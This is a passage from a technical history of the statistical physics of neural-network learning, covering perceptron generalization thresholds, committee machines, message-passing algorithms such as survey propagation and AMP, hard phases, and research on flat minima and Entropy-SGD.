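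With random labels, no solution remains above $\alpha \approx 0.83$ (Lucibello and Malatesta note that mathematicians proved this value only in 2024). With a teacher, the only solution left above $\alpha = 1.245$ is the teacher's rule, so a student that fits the examples would also be right on inputs from any other distribution. A student with continuous weights and a small error could still fail if the inputs changed, since most of them could then fall in the wedge where it disagrees with the teacher.

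Baum and Lyuu proved that the transition exists, though with a looser threshold. For $\alpha = 2.0821$, the probability that any other perceptron fits all the examples is vanishingly small. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, then determined when the expected number of wrong solutions vanishes, and found $\alpha = 1.448$. One can get this number by the same kind of count as for near misses. The expected number of wrong solutions at overlap $R$ is about

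$$\exp N\left[s(R) + \alpha\log\!\left(1-\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right)\right] ,$$

where $e^{N s(R)}$ is the number of binary vectors at that overlap. The bracket is negative for every $R$ below 1 once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.448. Between 1.245 and 1.448, a typical training set has no wrong solutions, but a few unusual ones have so many that the average is still enormous. Averaging the logarithm instead lowers the threshold by about 14%.

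A student may fail to find the teacher even when the data determine it. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that, for intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalization coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, where training can get stuck with a few errors left. In Lucibello and Malatesta's equations, the imperfectly generalizing solution disappears only at $\alpha \approx 1.492$. The range in which the data determine the teacher but training can still get stuck is an early example of what physicists later called a hard phase.

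### Committees of perceptrons

A single perceptron can only make one flat cut through the space of inputs. To get past this limit, physicists added a layer of hidden units. Rémi Monasson in Rome and Riccardo Zecchina in Turin wanted a single geometrical picture of such networks. Their paper *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* studied $K$ perceptrons that each receive their own $N/K$ inputs, with a fixed rule that combines their outputs. A committee machine outputs the majority sign, and a parity machine outputs the product of the $K$ signs.

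Different hidden units in a committee machine can form the majority, so many combinations of hidden outputs can produce the same labels. The full list of hidden outputs on the training set is called an internal representation. Each one that the network can realize occupies its own convex region of weight space. Gardner's volume is the total volume of these regions, and Monasson and Zecchina calculated how many there are of each size. In this picture, replica symmetry breaking means that the regions that matter gather in a small number of large, separate clusters, which happens when a network with few hidden units stores enough random patterns.

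Earlier calculations had put the storage capacity of networks with three hidden units at about 5 patterns per weight for the parity machine and 3 for the committee machine, compared with 2 for a single perceptron. Monasson and Zecchina found that for a large number $K$ of hidden units, the capacity grows slowly, as $\log_2 K$ for the parity machine and $\frac{16}{\pi}\sqrt{\ln K}$ for the committee machine.

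The two machines learn very differently when the teacher has the same architecture as the student. In a parity machine with many hidden units, each new example halves the number of remaining regions, and the student does no better than guessing until only one region is left. This happens at $\alpha = \log_2 K$ examples per weight, or about 10 for a thousand hidden units. The student is then in the teacher's region, and its error drops to about $0.62/\alpha$, the same law as for the simple perceptron.

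The committee machine's error falls smoothly, and is about $1.25/\alpha$ while $\alpha$ is large but much smaller than $K$. *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines* (Monasson and Zecchina, 1995) predicts that the number of contributing regions falls to one near $\alpha = K$, after which the error halves to $0.62/\alpha$. This crossover is an extrapolation, because the calculation holds only for $\alpha$ well below $K$. Holm Schwarze and John Hertz had already obtained the $0.62/\alpha$ law in 1992 for a fixed number of hidden units.

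The committee's learning curve has no distinctive feature near its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way. Worst-case guarantees depend on this number. Monasson and Zecchina explain that a typical teacher produces only a small fraction of all possible labelings, so the ability to fit the others has little effect on the typical error. For the parity machine, all labelings are equally likely at first, and the storage limit does appear in the learning curve. These results describe the average over teachers, so they do not contradict a guarantee that must hold for every teacher. Supporters of the two approaches nevertheless disagreed openly later.

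In *Analytical and Numerical Study of Internal Representations in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Cocco, Monasson and Zecchina tested the approach on a parity machine with binary weights. They reported that the predicted structure and learning transition agreed remarkably well with their numerical results.

In 1993 Schwarze and Hertz studied fully connected networks, the kind engineers used, in which every hidden unit receives all the inputs. Because the student's hidden units are interchangeable, learning now also requires each one to match a particular teacher unit. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* (1998) treats hidden units with smooth outputs. With few examples, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally. In the limit of many units, the error of this state stays at $1/3 - 1/\pi \approx 0.015$ however many examples are added, because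 the student captures only the part of the teacher that is linear in the inputs. At a critical $\alpha$ the units undergo a first-order transition and specialize. Earlier work on units with a sharp threshold had found that replica symmetry breaking lowers the critical $\alpha$ and makes the transition continuous, so whether the transition is abrupt depends on details of the model.

### The surveys and the end of the first wave

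By 1992 researchers had solved enough cases to sort them into types. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, let the student train at a temperature, so that it sometimes accepts a worse fit. They distinguished rules that the student can reproduce exactly from rules that its architecture cannot reproduce. For rules it can reproduce, simple approximations, such as averaging the volume instead of its logarithm, usually predict the right kind of curve. Averaging the volume gives the $1/\alpha$ of the rough count above, with the right power but the wrong constant.

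These approximations generally fail when the student cannot reproduce the rule. Seung and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature, which makes the student fit its examples more closely, can increase its error on new inputs. Learning such a rule can involve true spin-glass phases, with many equally good minima separated by high barriers. The Nishimori condition does not hold here, because the student's assumptions about the teacher are wrong.

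Timothy Watkin, Albrecht Rau and Michael Biehl published a long review in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1993. Opper and Kinzel's *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization* (1996) surveyed the perceptron problems that the replica method can solve. Andreas Engel and Christian Van den Broeck's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* followed in 2001, and Lucibello and Malatesta's 2025 lecture notes still cite it as their only general reference.

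Physicists' interest faded around 2001. Zdeborová's *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020) gives three reasons why the early work was not a theory of deep learning: the inputs had no structure, the networks had at most two layers, and nobody had a closed analysis of the gradient-based algorithms used for training. She was judging the work by the networks of 2020, so her list does not directly explain why interest faded.

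The first two limits are clear in all the models above. The third depends on the cost function. If it has a single minimum, as in Buhot and colleagues' case, the replica method predicts where gradient descent ends up. The method helps much less when there are many minima, since the result then depends on the path. Gabrié and colleagues add that the theory of training dynamics was mostly limited to online learning, in which the student sees each example only once.

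In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman listed the main open problems in the theory of machine learning. He asked why networks with very many parameters do not overfit, how many parameters they effectively have, and why gradient-based training does not get stuck in poor local minima. Zdeborová, who quotes his list, considered all of these questions still open 25 years later.

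## 2002 to 2018: message-passing algorithms, proofs and hard phases

Physicists in the 1990s could use replica calculations to find how well the best student could learn, but the calculations seldom gave them a fast algorithm that learned that well. Such algorithms came from work on logic puzzles, which some of the same physicists began to study with the cavity method.

### Survey propagation

In a satisfiability problem, $N$ variables can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make every clause in a list true. A clause is a condition such as "A or not B or C". In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked at random. As the number of clauses per variable increases, formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. In *Survey propagation*, Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina use the cavity method to place this change at about 4.267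 clauses per variable for large $N$. Simulations gave 4.27, and the rigorous lower and upper bounds at the time were 3.42 and 4.506.

Formulas just below the threshold have solutions, but ordinary search programs struggle to find them. According to the cavity calculation, their solutions split into many clusters that lie far apart. In a 2002 *Science* paper, Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina presented an algorithm that uses this picture.

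The algorithm passes messages between clauses and variables. In the simplest version, a clause sends a warning to one of its variables if all its other variables lean toward values that violate the clause. However, a variable may have to be true in one cluster and false in another, so plain warnings conflict. In survey propagation, each message is instead a survey, which estimates how often the warning would occur in a cluster picked at random. The program uses the surveys to fix some of the variables, simplifies the formula and repeats. When the remaining formula is easy, a conventional solver takes over.

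Braunstein and colleagues had no general proof that the messages converge, but they reported solving much larger problems than the best existing programs could. *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations*, written from a computer science perspective, calls the physicists' contribution ground-breaking and adds that the reasons for the algorithm's performance were not yet fully understood.

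Physicists wrote down the equations for a spin glass on a random graph about 16 years before they noticed that computer scientists were using the same equations as an algorithm, called belief propagation. Zdeborová and Krzakala's review *Statistical physics of inference* dates physicists' general search for algorithms to survey propagation, from which they learned that a cavity calculation can be used to solve a single problem, not only to describe a typical one.

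### Belief propagation for binary weights

Storing patterns in a perceptron with weights of ±1 is also a constraint satisfaction problem, with the weights as variables and the patterns as constraints. Krauth and Mézard had shown that such a perceptron can store up to about 0.83 random patterns per weight. But the known algorithms that didn't take exponentially long could store without error at most a number of patterns proportional to the logarithm of $N$, the number of weights.

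Braunstein and Zecchina solved problems with up to a million weights, at loads fairly close to the limit, in *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* (2006). Their messages estimate each weight's average over all solutions. The message from weight $i$ to a pattern combines information from all the other patterns, so that the pattern's own influence does not return to it as new evidence.

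Averaging each weight over many solutions mostly gives values between −1 and +1, so the result is not a solution. Braunstein and Zecchina therefore added a reinforcement term that feeds each weight's current bias toward +1 or −1 back into the next step, until every weight settles on one sign. The running time grows roughly as $N^2\log N$, little more than the time needed to read the patterns. A simplified version that handles one pattern at a time still stored about 0.5 patterns per weight.

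They said they were interested in brain-inspired hardware and in models of biological synapses, some of which seem to switch between a few discrete strengths. The success was also puzzling, because the theory described typical solutions as isolated points. The Turin group later explained it by rare clusters of solutions.

### Approximate message passing

In the teacher-student setting, the same idea gives an algorithm that physicists can analyze exactly. Belief propagation keeps a separate message for every pair of weight and example, while approximate message passing (AMP) needs only one number per weight and one per example. This reduction is possible because each weighted sum has very many small terms, so by the central limit theorem only its mean and variance matter. A message from a weight also hardly depends on which example receives it, so a single value with a small correction can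 replace the separate copies.

For the binary perceptron with Gaussian inputs $\mathbf{x}^\mu$ and labels $y^\mu$, let $m_i$ be the current estimate of the teacher's weight $w_i^*$, a number between −1 and 1. Step $k$ first predicts the weighted sum of each example:

$$\omega_\mu^k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i x_i^\mu m_i^{k-1} - V^k g_\mu^{k-1}, \qquad V^k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(m_i^{k-1}\right)^2 .$$

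The variance $V$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. It then compares the prediction with the label. The number

$$g_\mu^k = \frac{y^\mu}{\sqrt{2\pi V^k}}\,\frac{e^{-(\omega_\mu^k)^2/2V^k}}{H\!\left(-y^\mu\omega_\mu^k/\sqrt{V^k}\right)}$$

is large if the predicted sum has the wrong sign, and nearly zero if it is safely right. ($H$ is the Gaussian tail probability, as in Gardner's formula.) Finally, the weights move:

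$$m_i^k = \tanh\!\left(\lambda^k m_i^{k-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu x_i^\mu g_\mu^k\right), \qquad \lambda^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\mu \left(g_\mu^k\right)^2 .$$

If the estimates and corrections start at zero, the first step is Hebb's rule inside a hyperbolic tangent. Later steps give more influence to the examples that the current estimate gets wrong. The term $-V^k g_\mu^{k-1}$ removes the part of the prediction that example $\mu$ caused one step earlier, and $\lambda^k m_i^{k-1}$ makes the corresponding correction for the weights.

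Mézard had already derived equations of this type for the perceptron in 1989, but they usually diverged when iterated. According to *Statistical physics of inference*, most researchers thought this could not be fixed until Braunstein and Zecchina's results. The correction must use $g$ from the previous time step. Yoshiyuki Kabashima had published a version with the correct time indices, but it attracted little notice. In 2009, David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari rediscovered and named the method while working on compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal with mostly zero entries from few measurements.

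### State evolution and the replica formula

AMP is unusual among learning algorithms in that a recursion for two numbers, called state evolution, predicts its performance. Let $q$ be the overlap of the estimate with the teacher, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i w_i^*$. In the high-dimensional limit, the argument of the hyperbolic tangent behaves like $\lambda w_i^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. The recursion is then

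$$q^k = \mathbb{E}_z \tanh\!\left(\lambda^k+\sqrt{\lambda^k}\,z\right), \qquad \lambda^{k+1} = \frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-(q^k)^2}}\;\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{1}{H(u)}\right],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian and $u$ is a Gaussian of variance $q^k/(1+q^k)$. A better estimate makes the examples more informative, which in turn improves the estimate. Mathematicians have proved that state evolution is exact for random inputs, first for linear models and then for models like the perceptron.

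The replica method describes the same student with a function of the same two numbers,

$$f(q,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_z\log\cosh\!\left(\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda}\,z\right) - \frac{\lambda(1+q)}{2} + 2\alpha\int Dx\,H(tx)\log H(tx), \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

The last term is the one that appears for continuous weights. At the right stationary point, $f$ is the logarithm, per weight, of the fraction of weight vectors that fit all the examples. Its derivatives, simplified with the Nishimori condition, are

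$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda} = \tfrac12\left[\mathbb{E}_z\tanh\!\left(\lambda+\sqrt\lambda z\right)-q\right], \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial q} = \tfrac12\left[\Lambda(q)-\lambda\right],$$

where $\Lambda(q)$ stands for the right-hand side of the recursion for $\lambda$. Both derivatives vanish exactly where a further step of AMP changes nothing, so every fixed point of the algorithm is a stationary point of the replica formula. When there are several, the replica formula selects the one with the highest $f$, while AMP stops at the first one it reaches from $q=0$.

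### The hard phase of the binary perceptron

For the binary perceptron, the two selections differ over a range of $\alpha$. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, find that the data determine the teacher once $\alpha$ reaches about 1.249, but that AMP finds it only once $\alpha$ reaches about 1.493. Evaluating $f$ directly gives 1.245 for the first threshold, as in Lucibello and Malatesta's notes, but this small difference does not affect the argument.

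At $q=1$, where the student equals the teacher, $f$ is always $-\log 2$, because only one of the $2^N$ vectors is left. Below the lower threshold, another stationary point has a higher $f$, and imperfect students outnumber the teacher. Between the thresholds, $q=1$ has the highest $f$, but the other point remains a local maximum, and AMP gets stuck there. AMP's error falls from about 19% at the lower threshold to about 11% at the upper one, where the local maximum disappears and the error drops to zero.

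Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung's equations already contained the upper number, but before AMP nobody had explained what it meant for algorithms.

Physicists compare the hard phase to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point. The water eventually freezes because a small crystal forms and grows. A perceptron has no such local seed because every weight interacts with every other, so the time needed to reach the solution grows exponentially with $N$. In compressed sensing, engineers can provide a seed when they can choose the measurements. *Statistical physics of inference* describes measurement matrices arranged in a chain of coupled blocks, where recovery starts in an easy first block and spreads along the chain. This design, called spatial coupling, removes the hard phase and works with barely more measurements than the signal has nonzero entries.

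Much of that review sorts problems by whether the data contain enough information and whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. The type of phase transition determines both. If the transition is continuous, recovery becomes possible and easy at the same point, whereas a discontinuous transition generally comes with a hard phase.

Community detection, the task of finding groups in a network from its links alone, may or may not have a hard phase, depending on the number of groups. Suppose a network has two equal groups and each member has three links on average. Even if 2.3 of these lead to the member's own group and only 0.7 to the other, a large network contains too little information to sort its members better than by guessing. For two groups, mathematicians confirmed the threshold at which better sorting becomes possible. With five or more such groups, a hard phase appears.

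### Proofs of the replica formulas

Physicists could use state evolution to predict AMP's final performance, but for nonlinear models like the perceptron, nobody had proved that the replica formula gave the best achievable error. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for generalized linear models, in which each label depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, possibly with noise. From it they derived the optimal overlap and the optimal generalization error. Combined with the theorems on state evolution, these results show exactly where AMP is optimal.

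The proof moves gradually from the real problem to a trivial one. At the start, the labels depend on the teacher's weights. At the end, the student sees each weight separately with Gaussian noise, at signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$, and each label depends only on its own random numbers, some of which the student knows. This final problem splits into independent one-dimensional problems that can be solved by direct integration. Along the way, the logarithm changes by known terms plus a remainder, which contains the difference between the actual overlap $Q$ of a random solution and a number $q$ that the mathematician may choose.

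Barbier and colleagues call their method adaptive interpolation because they choose $q$ anew at each point of the path, setting it equal to the average of $Q$. The remainder then contains only the fluctuations of $Q$. The Nishimori condition makes these vanish in the limit, provided the student receives a very faint extra signal about the weights. Two choices of $\lambda$ then give a lower and an upper bound, both equal to the replica formula.

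The theorem covers many output rules, and hard phases depend strongly on the rule. A perceptron whose weights are a mixture of zeros and Gaussian numbers has no hard phase, so AMP is optimal at every $\alpha$. A much harder case is the "symmetric door", which outputs +1 if the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 otherwise. Flipping the sign of an input leaves its label unchanged, so the Hebbian first step averages to zero and gives AMP no initial information about the weights. With binary weights and balanced labels, the data determine the rule (up to an overall sign) from $\alpha = 1$, but AMP needs $\alpha = 1.566$. No lower value than 1 is possible, because each label supplies at most one bit and each weight takes one bit to specify. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned this rule only approximately, from considerably larger training sets.

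### The committee machine

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, extended the proof to networks with a hidden layer. Their main example is a committee machine whose $K$ hidden units each receive all $N$ inputs. The overlap becomes a $K\times K$ matrix with one entry for each pair of student and teacher hidden units. They built a version of AMP for this network, and in simulations with $N = 10{,}000$ its errors closely matched those predicted by state evolution.

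With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the student's units remain identical until $\alpha \approx 2.04$ examples per input dimension. They then specialize continuously, with no hard phase. With binary weights, the data determine the teacher once $\alpha$ reaches about 1.54. AMP begins to specialize at 1.58 and reaches zero error only at 1.99.

The gap widens as $K$ grows. In the limit of many hidden units, the best possible student stays at an error of about 28% until it has 7.65 examples per weight, or $\alpha = 7.65K$. Its error then jumps down and decays as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight, as it does in large committees whose units have separate inputs. AMP remains at 28% for any $\alpha$ that grows more slowly than $K^2$. With 100 hidden units, the best possible student would therefore need about 765 examples per input dimension to get below 28%, while AMP would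 need on the order of 10,000.

Aubin and colleagues justify returning to these models by the need to understand why neural networks work so well and by the limits of worst-case theory. Their theorem keeps $K$ fixed while $N$ goes to infinity, so $K$ is small relative to $N$. They call the case where $K$ grows in proportion to $N$ challenging even for the non-rigorous replica method. In 2023, Gabrié and colleagues still described deeper networks with layers of proportional width as a major challenge.

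These proofs do not cover replica results for a student that does not know how the data were generated, because the Nishimori condition then fails. When such a student minimizes a convex loss, which has no poor local minima, mathematicians have often been able to prove the results using AMP itself. Predictions that need replica symmetry breaking require different arguments. For sparse networks, including those in community detection, *Statistical physics of inference* could cite only partial proofs that belief propagation becomes exact.

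### Why a hard phase is not a proof of hardness

The theorems prove that AMP fails in the hard phase, but not that every fast algorithm does. Barbier and colleagues know of no fast algorithm that does better than AMP there and tend to believe none exists, though they call the question a formidable open problem.

Zdeborová and Krzakala conclude that the general conjecture, that a hard phase stops every efficient algorithm, is false. A known counterexample is the planted XOR-SAT problem. Someone picks a hidden assignment of true and false to a set of variables, and each constraint reveals whether the number of true variables in a random group of three is odd or even. With enough constraints, only the hidden assignment fits them all. Message passing and random search fail to find it, however many constraints per variable one adds. But the constraints are linear equations in arithmetic modulo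 2, so Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, solves them quickly.

They still think the intuition is mostly right, because elimination stops working as soon as a few of the equations contain errors. They regard the question of what makes such problems hard as the most fundamental one shared by statistical physics, inference and the theory of average-case complexity.

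An unconditional proof that no fast algorithm can find the teacher in the binary perceptron's hard phase is unlikely to come soon, because it would also settle whether P equals NP, a long-standing open problem in computer science. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed weight vector fits all the examples. If P equaled NP, every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly, and a fast algorithm would find the teacher throughout the hard phase. The NP-completeness of training a binary perceptron does not establish hardness here, because it concerns the worst possible data sets, not random ones. Researchers have instead proved hardness for restricted classes of algorithms, or on the assumption that another problem is hard, such as finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network.

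## 2015 to 2023: rare flat solutions and the Turin and Milan groups

Braunstein and Zecchina's message-passing algorithm could train large perceptrons with weights of ±1, although the theory of typical solutions suggested that no fast algorithm could. A group in Turin explained the discrepancy in 2015. Their explanation was about one small model, but it led to new training algorithms for deep networks and drew the physicists into a dispute over whether "flat" minima generalize better.

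### Why the search should have failed

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, counted the solutions at each distance $d$ from a typical solution, meaning a weight vector picked at random from those that store every pattern. The distance $d$ is the fraction of weights in which two vectors differ. For any positive number $\alpha$ of patterns per weight, they found no other solutions within a certain distance of the typical one, and this distance grows with $\alpha$.

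This zone is empty for the same reason that a binary teacher has no near misses. Few weight vectors lie so close, and each is very unlikely to get all the patterns right. The same kind of count shows that the empty zone at $\alpha = 0.8$ covers about 0.8% of the weights, so in a perceptron with a million weights the nearest other solution differs in at least 8,000 of them.

A search that changes a few weights at a time has nothing to guide it toward such a point. Huang and Kabashima expected the search to get stuck in one of the far more numerous states with a few errors left, and concluded that storing a fixed number of patterns per weight takes exponential time.

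But at least four algorithms did much better than that. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list capacities of 0.69 to 0.75 patterns per weight for them, compared with the theoretical maximum of 0.83. Their running times grow almost in proportion to the size of the input. Two of the four are simple enough that a biological synapse might carry them out.

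### Dense clusters and local entropy

Carlo Baldassi, Alessandro Ingrosso, Carlo Lucibello, Luca Saglietti and Riccardo Zecchina, all then at the Politecnico di Torino, studied the solutions these algorithms find. Starting from one solution, they flipped single weights at random and kept only the flips that led to another solution. They changed a sizable fraction of the weights this way, so the starting solution was not isolated. In the teacher-student version, the teacher is isolated, like a typical solution.

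Earlier calculations had missed these regions because they counted every solution once, and isolated solutions are exponentially more numerous. Baldassi and colleagues gave more weight to solutions with many neighbors. If $\mathcal N(\mathbf w,d)$ is the number of solutions at distance $d$ from $\mathbf w$, the local entropy is

$$S(\mathbf w,d)=\frac1N\log\mathcal N(\mathbf w,d) ,$$

and each solution $\mathbf w$ now counts with a weight of $e^{yNS(\mathbf w,d)}=\mathcal N(\mathbf w,d)^y$. At $y=0$ this is the ordinary count.

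To illustrate the reweighting with invented numbers, suppose that $e^{0.3N}$ solutions have $e^{0.01N}$ neighbors each, while $e^{0.1N}$ solutions have $e^{0.05N}$ neighbors each. The two groups have total weights of $e^{(0.3+0.01y)N}$ and $e^{(0.1+0.05y)N}$. The crowded solutions are a negligible fraction of an ordinary count, but they dominate above $y=5$. When $y$ is too large, the calculation predicts less than one solution at the center of the crowded region, so the Turin group stopped at the $y$ where this begins.

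They found dense clusters at every $\alpha$ below the capacity of 0.83. Close to the center of a cluster, nearly every weight vector is a solution. As $\alpha$ grows, the dense core shrinks, and it vanishes at the capacity. At $\alpha\approx0.77$ the curve of local entropy against distance changes shape, and the group speculated that a huge connected region breaks up there into separate pieces that are hard to find. This would explain why the known algorithms stop finding solutions at around 0.75.

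With a teacher, the same change occurs at $\alpha\approx1.1$, and the algorithms have trouble between about 1 and 1.5. The binary perceptron's hard phase begins only at 1.245, so finding a perfect fit becomes difficult somewhat before the data determine the teacher.

None of these results is a proof. The 2015 calculation assumes replica symmetry, and parts of its curves above 0.77 are geometrically impossible. *Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) added a step of replica symmetry breaking to a slightly different version of the calculation and again found the change near 0.77. One entropy was still negative, so they called the result a reasonable approximation. Gabrié and colleagues state as fact that polynomial-time algorithms cannot reach isolated solutions, but as with the hard phase, this is a belief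 based on experience with known algorithms. Research on the gap between capacity and what algorithms can reach continued in 2025 with *Binary perceptron computational gap*. For weights with several discrete values, *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) also describes isolated solutions and rare accessible clusters.

The reweighting also suggests an algorithm. For a whole number $y$, $\mathcal N(\mathbf w,d)^y$ is the number of ways to place $y$ solutions around a common center, so one can run several copies of the perceptron at once and pull them toward one another with gradually increasing force. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, tried this with simulated annealing, a random search at slowly falling temperature. With three coupled copies at $\alpha=0.3$, the number of steps grew as $N^{1.7}$, or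 about 400,000 steps for 6,401 weights. Without coupling, the number of steps grew exponentially. The search then solved no problem of that size in a reasonable time, and the fitted curve gives about 3 billion steps.

### Do dense solutions generalize better?

In the teacher-student problem, solutions at the center of dense clusters have a lower generalization error than typical ones. In a plot by Baldassi and colleagues, their error lies between that of a random solution and that of the Bayes-optimal average over all solutions. At one example per weight, the replica equations give an error of about 31% for the random solution and 23% for the Bayes-optimal average. In networks with 10,001 weights, solutions found by one of the simple algorithms fall on the curve predicted for dense clusters.

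One way to understand the result is that a solution surrounded by many others is close to their average. The group gives a similar Bayesian explanation, in which such a solution represents a whole region.

They also trained a multilayer network with binary weights on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The smallest network that learned the whole training set misclassified 2.4% of the test images, and one with around ten million weights misclassified 1.25%. A random walk away from the trained solution, through other solutions with zero training error, led to regions with fewer neighboring solutions and a higher test error, so training error alone cannot explain the difference.

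### Entropy-SGD

Deep networks have continuous weights, and engineers train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the loss in small steps computed from random batches of examples. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the count of neighboring solutions by an integral. The team included Baldassi, Zecchina and Yann LeCun. Instead of minimizing the loss $L$, their algorithm maximizes

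$$F(\mathbf w)=\log\int d\mathbf w'\,\exp\!\left[-L(\mathbf w')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\mathbf w-\mathbf w'\rVert^2\right],$$

where a larger $\gamma$ restricts the integral to a smaller neighborhood. For a valley with lowest loss $L_0$ and curvatures $h_i$ in the different directions, the value at the bottom is $-L_0-\frac12\sum_i\log(h_i+\gamma)$ plus a constant. A wide valley can therefore beat a slightly deeper but narrower one.

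Nobody can compute this integral for a real network, but its gradient is simple, $\gamma(\langle\mathbf w'\rangle-\mathbf w)$. An inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy SGD steps explores nearby weights to estimate the average position $\langle\mathbf w'\rangle$, and the outer loop moves the weights toward it. In most of the training runs $\gamma$ increases, so the search starts with broad features of the landscape and ends with fine ones.

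The gains were small. On MNIST, a fully connected network had an error of 1.37% with Entropy-SGD and 1.39% with an ordinary optimizer, and a convolutional network had 0.50% and 0.51%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Entropy-SGD was slightly worse (7.81% compared with 7.71%). It did help on newspaper text, where a recurrent network with 66 million weights reached a perplexity of 77.7 instead of 78.6 (lower is better) and needed only 25 passes over the data instead of 55.

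Chaudhari and colleagues also derived a bound that favors their algorithm, assuming the loss has no directions of nearly zero curvature. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic. In a small network they examined, about 94% of the directions were nearly flat.

### Continuous weights at Bocconi

Zecchina moved to Bocconi in Milan in 2017, and the work continued there. He describes his main interest as the study and design of learning algorithms, both for modern AI and for models with biological constraints. Lucibello, who did his doctorate in Rome under Parisi and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi, wants to use the methods of statistical physics to explain machine learning and build algorithms. The group also works on associative memory and diffusion models.

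Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, first tested the idea in a committee machine with nine hidden units, small enough for belief propagation to estimate the local entropy. The network learned to tell dresses from coats in 500 images. They compared several versions of SGD, Entropy-SGD and Replicated-SGD, which uses coupled copies of the network. The algorithms that ended in regions of higher local entropy also made fewer test errors.

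For deep networks they used local energy, the average rise in training error when random noise disturbs the weights, which takes less compute to calculate. Entropy-SGD and Replicated-SGD ended in flatter minima by this measure too. The table gives test errors in percent after the same number of passes over the data.

| Network and images | SGD | Replicated-SGD | Entropy-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
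| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 13.8 | 13.5 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 45.2 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny ImageNet | 41.4 | 39.8 | 38.6 |

The improvement is a few tenths of a point in some rows of the table and nearly four points in one. Pittorino and colleagues say Entropy-SGD now helped on images because of a better training schedule. They tuned its $\gamma$ by hand and did not try to match the best published errors, so the table doesn't show whether the improvement would hold against the strongest baselines.

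Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), published in 2021, is another optimizer that looks for flat minima. Gabrié and colleagues derive it from a second-order approximation of the local entropy.

The Bocconi group also asked where flat regions come from. According to *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), they form where many minima merge around high-margin solutions, which classify every training example correctly and far from the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are both standard in deep learning and seem to favor such regions. Pittorino and colleagues cite calculations that show this in shallow networks.

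Gabrié and colleagues summarize a later calculation for a classifier with binary weights on top of a fixed random layer. As the number of weights grows, solutions first appear at one threshold. Regions of high local entropy, where solutions generalize well, appear abruptly at a second, higher threshold. If algorithms can find only these regions, a network needs more weights for training to succeed than for a solution to exist, which would be one reason very large networks are easy to train.

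### The rescaling objection

Flatness depends on how one writes down the weights. A hidden ReLU with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes $v\max(0,wx)$ to the output. Multiplying $w$ by 100 and dividing $v$ by 100 leaves the function, and therefore the generalization error, unchanged. But the curvature of a squared loss rises by a factor of 10,000 along $v$ and falls by the same factor along $w$. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, states the objection that one can turn flat minima into sharp ones without affecting generalization. Pittorino and colleagues trace this objection to a 2017 paper by Laurent Dinh and others. It applies directly to the integral in Entropy-SGD, which measures distance in the raw weights.

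One reply is to make the noise proportional to each weight, as the local energy does. If $w$ becomes 100 times larger, so does its noise, and the disturbed network computes exactly what it did before the rescaling. Another is to fix the length of each hidden unit's weight vector, as Pittorino and colleagues did in their committee machine. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) removes the network's symmetries before studying its flat regions. Binary weights avoid most of the problem because they cannot be rescaled, so the objection doesn't apply to the original 2015 result.

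These repairs give flatness a consistent meaning, but they don't establish that it causes good generalization. The main evidence for deep networks is a correlation. Pittorino and colleagues rely on a large comparison from 2019 in which local energy was among the best predictors of test error, and Gabrié and colleagues wrote in 2023 that numerical results consistently show the link. Experiments with flatness-seeking optimizers come closer to a causal test, but the optimizers also change other things. Chaudhari and colleagues note that their optimizer resembles a known method that averages the weights over many steps, and the averaging may account for part of the gain.

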